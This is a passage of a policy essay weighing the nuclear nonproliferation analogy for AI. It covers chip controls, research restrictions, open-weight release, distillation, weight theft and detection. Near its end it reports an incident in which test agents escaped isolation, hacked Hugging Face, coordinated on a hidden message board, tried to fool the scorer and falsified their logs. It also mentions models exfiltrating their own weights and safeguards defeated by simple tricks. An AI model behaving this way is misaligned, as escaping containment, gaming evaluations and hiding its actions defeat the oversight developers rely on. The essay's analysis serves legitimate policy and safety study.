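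Kapoor and Narayanan dismiss the physical bottleneck too quickly, since anyone who wants to train a frontier model still needs chips from a handful of suppliers. Their "months" are the time until people can download or rent a comparable model. The formula above gives years for a group that must train its own model on few chips. But nobody needs to train a model that is free to download, so the shorter period applies while developers publish weights. A government could lengthen it by forbidding publication, but Kapoor and Narayanan mainly fear the controls they expect to follow: first licences for releases, then limits on access to models over the internet, and perhaps restrictions on where researchers may travel. They want supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop.

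Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience instead, and cybersecurity is their best example. When worms spread through the early internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved browsers and operating systems, issued patches faster and paid people who reported bugs. Security researchers also built automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to the systems they were testing. During the transition, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, so they want AI-assisted security testing and bug bounties to reach those places too.

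On biosecurity, they point out that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill as well as information. Governments can screen synthetic biology orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by attempting an attack with AI's help. These defences work just as well against terrorists who don't use chatbots.

The weak point of resilience is that it may never be built. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at that. Nonproliferation is tempting because a president can restrict a few AI companies almost alone. The brittleness argument also applies mainly to governments that treat restriction as their chief defence, and a country that controls chips can screen DNA orders as well.

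Kapoor and Narayanan's original Knight First Amendment Institute essay sorts resilience policies into four groups. Policies in three of them, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection, should help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth group presents a harder conflict. It consists of spreading AI more widely, for example through open models, so that defenders have it and no single flaw exposes everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they cautiously recommend it anyway because they doubt there will be one.

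### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to launch and almost impossible to defend against. They think defence may eventually win in cybersecurity, but attackers could have the advantage for a while first. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had prepared for. They call it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one technology will prove both catastrophic and too hard to defend against, but give no calculation. The reply is most persuasive for an autonomous successor, since a society can't recover from a shock after losing control of its own institutions.

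If resilience isn't enough, the restriction has to last, and MIRI wants a halt that could go on for decades. If the compute required falls threefold each year, it drops almost 60,000-fold in ten years, so a limit on chips couldn't work for that long by itself. Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would need at least some restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, nearly two years' progress at the old rate. Another jump like that could come without warning. Researchers might also find a completely different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips.

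The draft agreement therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

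Chip limits alone would prevent some algorithmic innovation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models, and estimated the computing behind each original experiment. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. The estimates leave out failed experiments, so researchers used more computing than this, although they could probably have managed with less if necessary. The computing required is also rising, and if the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the biggest gains appear in big runs is further evidence that chip limits would slow innovation. But a cap cannot stop ideas that somebody can test on a few chips. A quarter of the innovations on Barnett's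 list took almost no operations to develop but needed a lot of hardware to test at scale, so a limit on chips could stop some that a limit on operations would miss.

Research restrictions could gain a good deal of time even if some research evaded them. If they slowed the yearly fall in the number of chips needed from threefold to 1.5-fold, the requirement would take ten years to drop from 960 chips to 16, compared with less than four. One secret discovery as large as the Transformer would then shorten those ten years by nearly five.

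Restricting research has serious drawbacks, and MIRI calls it "normally a bad idea". It would also hurt people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. If chip performance per dollar stopped improving for five years, hospitals and other permitted users would get about a seventh of the computing per dollar that they would have got on the present trend. The restrictions would also cover more than the word "research" suggests. The draft counts the selection and generation of training data among the methods of frontier AI, and Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the recent progress. Supplying that data is already a large business, with one company, Surge AI, having had more than $1 billion in revenue, so officials might have to decide which ordinary commercial contracts count as forbidden research.

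There are legal precedents, but they are uncomfortable. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled it. Scher and colleagues also cite the American controls that treated encryption, which now protects online banking, as a munition until 1996. Kapoor and Narayanan use the same controls as a warning, since the government even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software, and later retreated.

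The nuclear regime could survive the spread of bomb designs because the materials remained hard to make. MIRI's plan would have to control the knowledge as well as the hardware, and for much longer than any company has kept its methods secret. Barnett also points out that interviews with human researchers achieve little once AI systems can do the research.

### A delay that defenders use

Still, the two sides would support some of the same measures this year. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems may help in the short run. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want roughly what she wants, such as delaying open releases of new abilities by a year or two. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has a related proposal in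 which the government would respond if the automation of AI research passed a set threshold. It would encourage companies to move computing power and staff into spreading existing AI or into safety and resilience.

It is easier to judge how much delay is enough for bioterrorism than for a successor AI. A government preparing for bioterrorism can list what an extra year is for, then check afterwards whether laboratories are screening their orders and warehouses hold enough masks. Delaying a successor AI would give alignment researchers time to work on defenses, but nobody knows whether they need two years or thirty.

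## Copied, leaked and distilled models

Chip controls can delay a group that has to train its own model, perhaps by years, but they do much less against a group that can obtain someone else's.

### A bomb and a file

A company can copy a trained model's weights at almost no cost, whereas a country that wants a second nuclear warhead needs more plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants to make it. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit a second can transfer it in about 43 minutes.

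Nobody can take back copies of a model's weights. Recovering stolen plutonium deprives the thief of it, but police who seize a drive of stolen weights can't know how many copies the thief made. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what developers permanently give up by publishing weights. They can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, or withdraw the model, and anyone who downloads it can strip out its safeguards.

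Bomb designs are also information, but someone who has a design still needs fissile material to use it. A leaked model is closer to the material itself because the expensive work of training it is already done, and unlike plutonium, it can be easily copied.

A model's abilities can spread in four ways. The developer may publish the weights, a thief may steal them, a competitor may imitate the model by distillation, or researchers may carry the methods to another company or country.

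### Open release

Chip controls affect which companies can train a model worth publishing, but not who downloads it. Even their effect on training has been limited. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Yet the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by months.

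Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index, which combines many tests, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months by this measure, and six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score on the index itself.

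The true lag is probably longer, since closed developers don't always release their best models. Open models also tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, which compares results from 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and in simulated networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In one simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the lag behind closed models had been six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results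 may overstate all the models' abilities.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, likewise found GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking and about six months behind overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the longer figure for its successor, GLM-5.3. The newest measurement, from 3 December, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counted the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days and Amazon Ergo took 177. The estimates range from three to ten months, depending on the test, and a steady trend is hard to see.

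A head start of a few months can still be useful. Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could write sophisticated attacks by itself, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this head start ended less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, when anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the paper's simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from the open models it tested.

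### Distillation

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without having its weights. It sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Nuclear technology has no close parallel, since nobody can obtain plutonium through remote access to someone else's reactor.

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies have extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They got around regional restrictions by buying access through grey-market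 intermediaries known as "transfer stations". Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

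The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research method, but they say these companies broke the American developers' terms of use. It is harder to tell how much of the companies' progress came from distillation. The agencies say it made training a frontier model much quicker and cheaper for the companies.

The agencies base their view largely on the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. Billions of tokens is not much compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it trained V3. But a small amount of data can matter a great deal late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or use tools, and the agencies describe data of that kind.

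Some of the dates are also puzzling. The NSA, CISA and the FBI list the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek could not have used either to train the original R1, which came out in early 2025, but it may have used them for later versions, such as V3.2, released in December 2025.

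Distillation probably explains only part of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. The agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, one of two models in which AISI saw unusually large jumps in hacking ability. But Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

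Distillation lets a company buy the output of chips it isn't allowed to import, because the stronger model runs in somebody else's data centre. Chip controls still limit how large a model the company can train on that output. To stop distillers from querying American models, the NSA, CISA and FBI want American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. A developer could also keep its best model off the market, but it would then lose legitimate customers as well as distillers.

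### Theft and the movement of people

Hendrycks and colleagues expect thieves to include employees as well as hackers and foreign spies. Some employees may believe that everyone should have access to the technology, or that AI systems deserve freedom. Unlike a warhead, an advanced model might also copy itself, sending its own weights out of the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest limiting such a model's hacking skills and cutting its connections to outside networks.

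Ideas are harder to guard than weights, because researchers carry them in their heads. A rival country could pressure a researcher who is visiting family there to reveal a company's methods before letting them leave. Chip controls can't prevent this, but a country that learns a new training method still needs chips to use it.

Secrecy failed in the nuclear case too. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. According to one study that Hatz reviews, he had limited or ambiguous success. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Because of such leaks, Ord doubts that an AI project could keep a secret lead for long.

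Those leaks didn't give the recipients a bomb straight away. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, but first it had to build a reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium. Libya bought a warhead design from A. Q. Khan's network and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Khan did more damage with centrifuges than with warhead designs, because producing the fissile material was harder than designing the warhead. He copied centrifuge plans while working for a Dutch company in the 1970s, and his network later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

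### Running a copied model

Somebody who copies a model still needs chips to run it, but this second barrier is low for a single copy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an ordinary server with eight of them can hold GLM-5.3 with plenty of room to spare. MIRI's draft agreement would leave twice that many chips unmonitored.

Much the same holds for a larger model. Tunguz puts Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Compressed to half a byte each, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes. Holding them takes 18 H100s, just over MIRI's limit of 16. But six of Nvidia's newer B300s, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could also hold the model, and they would count as only 15 H100s because the limit is based on computing power rather than memory.

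People also don't need to own chips to run these models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a single hosting company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. Running one of AISI's long simulated attacks with 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Real software is not much more expensive to attack. Firefox's developers publish security fixes some time before users receive them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from these fixes to the flaws behind them, and it built working attacks on six versions of the browser. If a victim merely loaded a web page, the attacker could steal their saved passwords. The computing cost about $1,000 per release, far less than any option open to a terrorist group short of plutonium.

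The barrier is higher for anyone who wants to run many copies. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 AI researchers working at once. If each needed its own eight-chip server, they would occupy 80,000 H100s, about as many as Cottier and Bye estimate for the whole Horinger site. But one server can handle many users at once, and at 50 researchers per server the total falls to 1,600 H100s. That is still too many to fit in a garage, but few enough that inspectors could miss them.

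So chips limit what a country, a large company or a runaway AI could do with a copied model, but they hardly limit a single attacker. Toner takes the same view of export controls, which she calls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. A single copy is also getting easier to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

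### Security against terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their weights well enough to stop a well-funded terrorist organisation or an ideologically motivated employee. Companies would give each employee access only to what the job requires, watch for insider threats, and vet new hires with the government's help. They might also announce, truthfully or not, that they had hidden backdoors in their weights, to make a thief afraid to use them.

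They don't think companies can keep out a superpower, and they advise against trying, which could take years of extreme effort. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Forcing these researchers out would send their talent abroad, and the company would have to move everyone else to an isolated site.

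This is a sensible compromise if the main danger is terrorism, because China has its own reasons not to arm terrorists. It is much less reassuring if the main danger is an autonomous successor, because a superpower that stole its weights could lose control of it just as easily as the company that trained it. Christiano's demand for security that can prevent theft fits that worry better, even if that security is expensive.

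Protecting weights from theft is also no use if the developer publishes them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, because an engineered pathogen could spread far beyond the control of whoever released it.

### Whether the controls would escalate

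In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls of this kind to expand to include licences for releases and limits on online access, because chip controls alone can't keep a capability from the public. A government would face the same demand again with each new generation of models, whereas the nuclear regime didn't need rebuilding every few years.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is encryption. The US government controlled exports of encryption software and proposed that encryption products include a backdoor through which officials could read private messages. Protesters printed the code of one encryption method on T-shirts, and court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have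 criminalized publishing any description of bomb-making on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

In both cases, officials sought far more power than they needed. The cases are weaker evidence that such powers keep growing, because both times the government got less than it asked for. The bomb-making law suggests that legislators can sometimes write a narrow rule without expanding it later.

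A ban on publishing models with expert-level virology skills would be very narrow and would leave most open models alone. Hendrycks and colleagues would let approved scientists use the dangerous skills through a hosted service that checks who they are. Few other people need such a model on their own computer. Hacking is a harder case, because defenders want the same tools as attackers. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued for GLM-5.3 on the grounds that smaller security teams should have advanced tools too.

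Even the narrow rule needs somebody to test models before publication. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather avoid licences and hold developers partly liable if their models help to cause a disaster. Liability might make a developer careful, but nobody can retrieve a file that thousands of people have downloaded. For open weights, the rule would probably need an approval step, which is effectively a licence. The testers would also have to leave a margin, since a user could further train a model just below the line on virology. As training gets cheaper, more developers would come under the rule each year.

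The biggest risk of escalation comes from a developer outside the agreement. If one company anywhere published a forbidden model, other governments could either accept its availability or start blocking downloads and searching for copies, which is what Kapoor and Narayanan fear. China's participation would therefore matter more than the agreement's exact wording, and there is a little evidence that it is possible. Axios reports that the Chinese company Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing the weights, although nobody seems to have forced it to wait, and two weeks is a very short buffer. The United States has not gone much further, since the White House's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover open models.

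If China did join, a virology rule could probably avoid most of the escalation for some years. A rule meant to prevent a successor would be harder to keep narrow. Testers would have to look for something like the ability to do AI research without human help, which comes from the same general skill at programming and reasoning that most customers are paying for.

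## The absence of a single, visible catastrophe

Critics of the nuclear comparison often object that AI has nothing like a detonation, which can mean three things. The first is that AI becomes more valuable by degrees, without the sudden change in position that a country gets from its first bomb. This bears on the line that states promise not to cross. The second is that the harm from AI may be spread out and hard to trace, unlike a nuclear explosion, which is hard to mistake for anything else. This bears on the means of finding out who has crossed the line. The third is that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima, which showed the world what the bomb could do. This bears on the motive for signing an agreement.

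### A line to forbid

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could sort states by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before a certain date. In their AI Frontiers commentary, Horowitz and Kahn call the bomb's strategic value binary, meaning that a state either has the bomb or doesn't. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much a first bomb matters. They group AI with aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity, whose value depends on how well they perform.

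Aircraft carriers are an awkward example, because governments once limited them by treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons of carriers each, and Japan 81,000. So states can agree to limit something whose value grows by degrees, but they have to bargain over every number, and a state with a lower limit may come to resent it. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

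The line between having and not having a bomb is also less sharp than Horowitz and Kahn suggest, since Israel has never openly tested a weapon and NPT members can come very close to a bomb without breaking the rules. But the nuclear regime does have an agreed endpoint. Everybody knows that the 20 per cent limit on enrichment is meant to keep states away from a bomb, whereas many people doubt that the danger behind MIRI's training limit exists.

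### How sensors pick up a nuclear test

The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, by detecting radioactive particles in the air. British and American weather aircraft collected the particles on paper filters in the days and weeks after the explosion, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Some senior American officials did not want to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw further intelligence.

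Underground tests are harder to detect because the rock traps most of the radioactive material. Seismometers can pick up the shock, but they pick up earthquakes too. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so it produces strong compression waves and comparatively weak surface waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which usually makes the surface waves much stronger. With a small event, background noise may hide the surface waves, making it difficult to tell an explosion from an earthquake.

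In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that seismologists did not set either number. Each government was judging how much doubt it could accept, knowing that inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

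Detection has improved much since then. The network that governments built for the 1996 test-ban treaty combines seismometers with sensors for underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. It registered all six of North Korea's tests. But a state can build a bomb without testing it. The United States had not tested the bomb design it used on Hiroshima, and South Africa built its six warheads without a confirmed test. IAEA inspectors therefore look for missing nuclear material rather than waiting for a test.

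### What would give away a dangerous model

The nearest equivalent to a seismic signal is probably a very large training run. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every run above a certain size in advance. Data centres would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint technical body would compare them with chip inventories. Each country would get some warning of what the other was doing, and neither would have to stop building AI.

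However, a seismometer detects the explosion itself, while a computing log records only how much computation was done. The same 10^26 operations might produce a good medical assistant or a system that can escape its developer. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that benign AI would be difficult to tell from dangerous AI. Telling earthquakes from nuclear tests is a similar problem, but inspectors could drill for radioactive debris at the site of a suspicious tremor. After a suspicious training run, they would find a file of numbers and have to test how the model behaves, which works badly if the model recognises the test.

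Daley argues that each additional check also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement, and that better AI tools for analysing the records would reveal more of these secrets as well as more cheating. Governments would respond by handing over less information. That would leave more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand stricter checks.

Some dangerous abilities might give no signal when they first appear. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there will probably be no counterpart to the paper filters when someone deploys the first superintelligence. Neither great power is likely to know exactly when its rival has deployed one, and people may take a long time to agree that it has happened.

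### Harm that comes after release

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) contrasts the release of an AI model with a nuclear launch, which an American president can order alone and which could directly kill millions of people. Releasing a model is also a momentous decision for the head of an AI company, but the harm comes later, when other people use the model to develop biological weapons, attack infrastructure or manipulate markets. She quotes two writers in *Foreign Affairs* who see nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

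The gap between the decision and the harm makes blame hard to assign. If a released model helps someone manipulate a market, investigators may never learn that AI was involved, and if they do, the developer can reasonably blame the manipulator. Gibbons still finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning against leaving such decisions to single individuals. She wants the US government to have time to deal with threats from advanced AI, and Toner hopes for something similar from an adaptation buffer.

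A release has a date and a company's name attached to it, so governments could regulate it even if they couldn't trace the harm, as with the proposed ban on publishing models with expert virology skills. Harm can also occur before any release, and then Gibbons's distinction matters less. The clearest example so far involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to publish.

*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's CISAC, compares AI's spread-out harms to nuclear winter, the worldwide cold and crop failure that could follow if soot from burning cities blocked out the sun. Its examples of these harms are disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken people's shared sense of reality. The essay warns that comparing AI to nuclear war encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous.

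Some AI harm spreads without a single, visible catastrophe. Even a nuclear winter would begin with explosions, and governments could reduce the danger by cutting the number of warheads. Distrust that builds up over years from millions of fake images has no such starting point, so a nonproliferation regime would have very little to inspect. Rules for platforms and products suit this kind of harm much better.

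### The missing Hiroshima

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the nuclear regime depended on a unique global consensus about the danger, which came from the bomb's use. Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, used the same history to argue for acting early. In an essay of 6 July 2026, quoted in Bernama's *UK's Cooper*, she wrote that nuclear agreements came only after a display of the bomb's "terrifying power", and that "we cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima".

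Agreement came slowly after Hiroshima, though. The Baruch Plan failed within two years, and states did not sign the NPT until 23 years after the bombing. By then, four more countries had tested bombs. Hiroshima had also shown other governments that the weapon worked, and two weeks later Stalin put a special committee in charge of building a Soviet one.

Near misses have sometimes led to agreements. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed the partial test ban. Accidents at nuclear power stations have had mixed results. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments concluded two binding conventions, one on giving early notice of an accident and one on sending help. The fallout had crossed borders, and the IAEA already had the experts and the standing to draft a treaty. The partial meltdown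 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released very little radiation, and it led to reforms in the American industry but no treaty. A visible disaster can give governments a motive to sign a treaty, but it helps a great deal if an institution is ready to draft one. AI has no institution with the standing that the IAEA had in 1986.

### A threshold that nobody can rehearse

People who expect an autonomous successor respond to the point about continuous value that AI does have a threshold, the moment when a system permanently escapes human control. Others expect a different threshold, at which superintelligence gives one country a lead that no other can close. Horowitz and Kahn concede that this could make AI's value binary, but they call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept.

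These two thresholds have opposite effects on governments' motive to sign an agreement. Every government has a reason to stay well away from the line if crossing it means losing control, but the leading country has a reason to hurry if crossing it means permanent dominance. Daley thinks that in the second case even an exchange of warnings would appeal only to the country that was behind. A decisive lead would therefore give AI a sharp line like the bomb's, but there would be much less interest in agreeing not to cross it.

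The risk of losing control of AI should give every country a reason to agree, but the disaster itself could leave nobody to learn from it. After 1945, governments could study the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and change their behaviour. *Warning shots* argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone, and that nobody can count on a smaller one first. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves open whether warnings will come, but says humanity is not prepared to make full use of them. One reason is that nobody can yet analyse in detail what goes wrong inside a model.

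All this restores the comparison with the bomb only for people who already accept that a successor is possible. Hiroshima convinced people who knew no physics, but evidence about a future AI takeover has much less effect on people who start out doubtful. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, and would raise it to 1 per cent if testers found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

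A rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent implies that the sceptics considered such a finding about ten times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it was not. Someone who started at 10 per cent and gave the finding the same weight would end up at about 53 per cent, thinking catastrophe more likely than not, while the sceptics would still think it very unlikely. A treaty based on the successor argument would therefore need evidence strong enough to persuade people who start near zero.

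### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, and their task was to solve a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident".

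Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the timeline. The main attack began on 8 July, two days after Cooper's essay appeared, and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were responsible.

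OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. They found that 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged about 70,000 messages, and that 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the 700 wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted the test's answers, but the investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any of the problems.

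Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was surprised by how far the agents cooperated. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes agents that risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something useful. Some also tried to falsify the records of their actions, with limited success.

OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the breach had begun in May. The company supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts they studied, and it left the exact instructions it gave the agents out of its report. OpenAI says it did not intend any of this behaviour, and none of the published findings contradict that.

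### How well the incident served as a warning

According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a useful warning has to be plausible, come early enough for people to react, make a strong impression and happen suddenly. The break-in met most of these criteria. It really happened, it unfolded within days, and OpenAI could still deactivate the prototype afterwards. But it made a much weaker impression than Hiroshima, because nobody died and the victim was a company most people had never heard of.

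The attack was also stronger evidence about some things than about others. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) reports that Epoch AI already expected frontier models to be capable of such an attack, based on expert assessments and hacking tests, so there had been advance warning of the capability. Whether a model will use that capability without permission is a separate question, and it matters more to the argument about a successor.

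Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is a personal impression, and no scale exists to measure it. OpenAI stresses that the agents had a narrow goal, and the published findings do not suggest that they sought power for its own sake. A sceptic can fairly describe the episode as extreme cheating on a test. Still, it showed that AI agents can break out, deceive and work together against their developer's wishes even when their goal is narrow.

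The incident also suggests that developers cannot be relied on to notice a dangerous model. After the explosion at Chernobyl, workers at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away detected the fallout within two days. OpenAI was running the agents itself, yet it took a week after the attack's peak to identify them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold at which OpenAI has pledged to pause development. When Nolan wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

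The break-in had a modest political effect. Within about a week, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that there was some nuance but that people "aren't wrong to be concerned". In September, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told world leaders that he wanted rules to prevent the spread of rogue AI. *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* (Hughes, 2026) reported that this put him at odds with President Trump. Yet two days earlier, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) had reported that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control. It is hard to tell how much of this activity the break-in caused, since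 Cooper and others were already calling for rules.

So far, the incident looks more like Three Mile Island than Hiroshima. It did limited damage and alarmed the industry. OpenAI, the company responsible, says it responded by improving its monitoring and the isolation of models under test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

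A near miss can also make people less careful. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes people who treat the Cold War's close calls as proof that nuclear war was never likely, because no city burned. Someone could read the Hugging Face incident the same way, since the victim stopped the attack and OpenAI eventually found the cause. Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear. The agents in this incident were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and agents that tried to fool human investigators could hide far more. A company that caught them might also decide not to tell anyone.

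## Who would agree to such a regime, and who would enforce it

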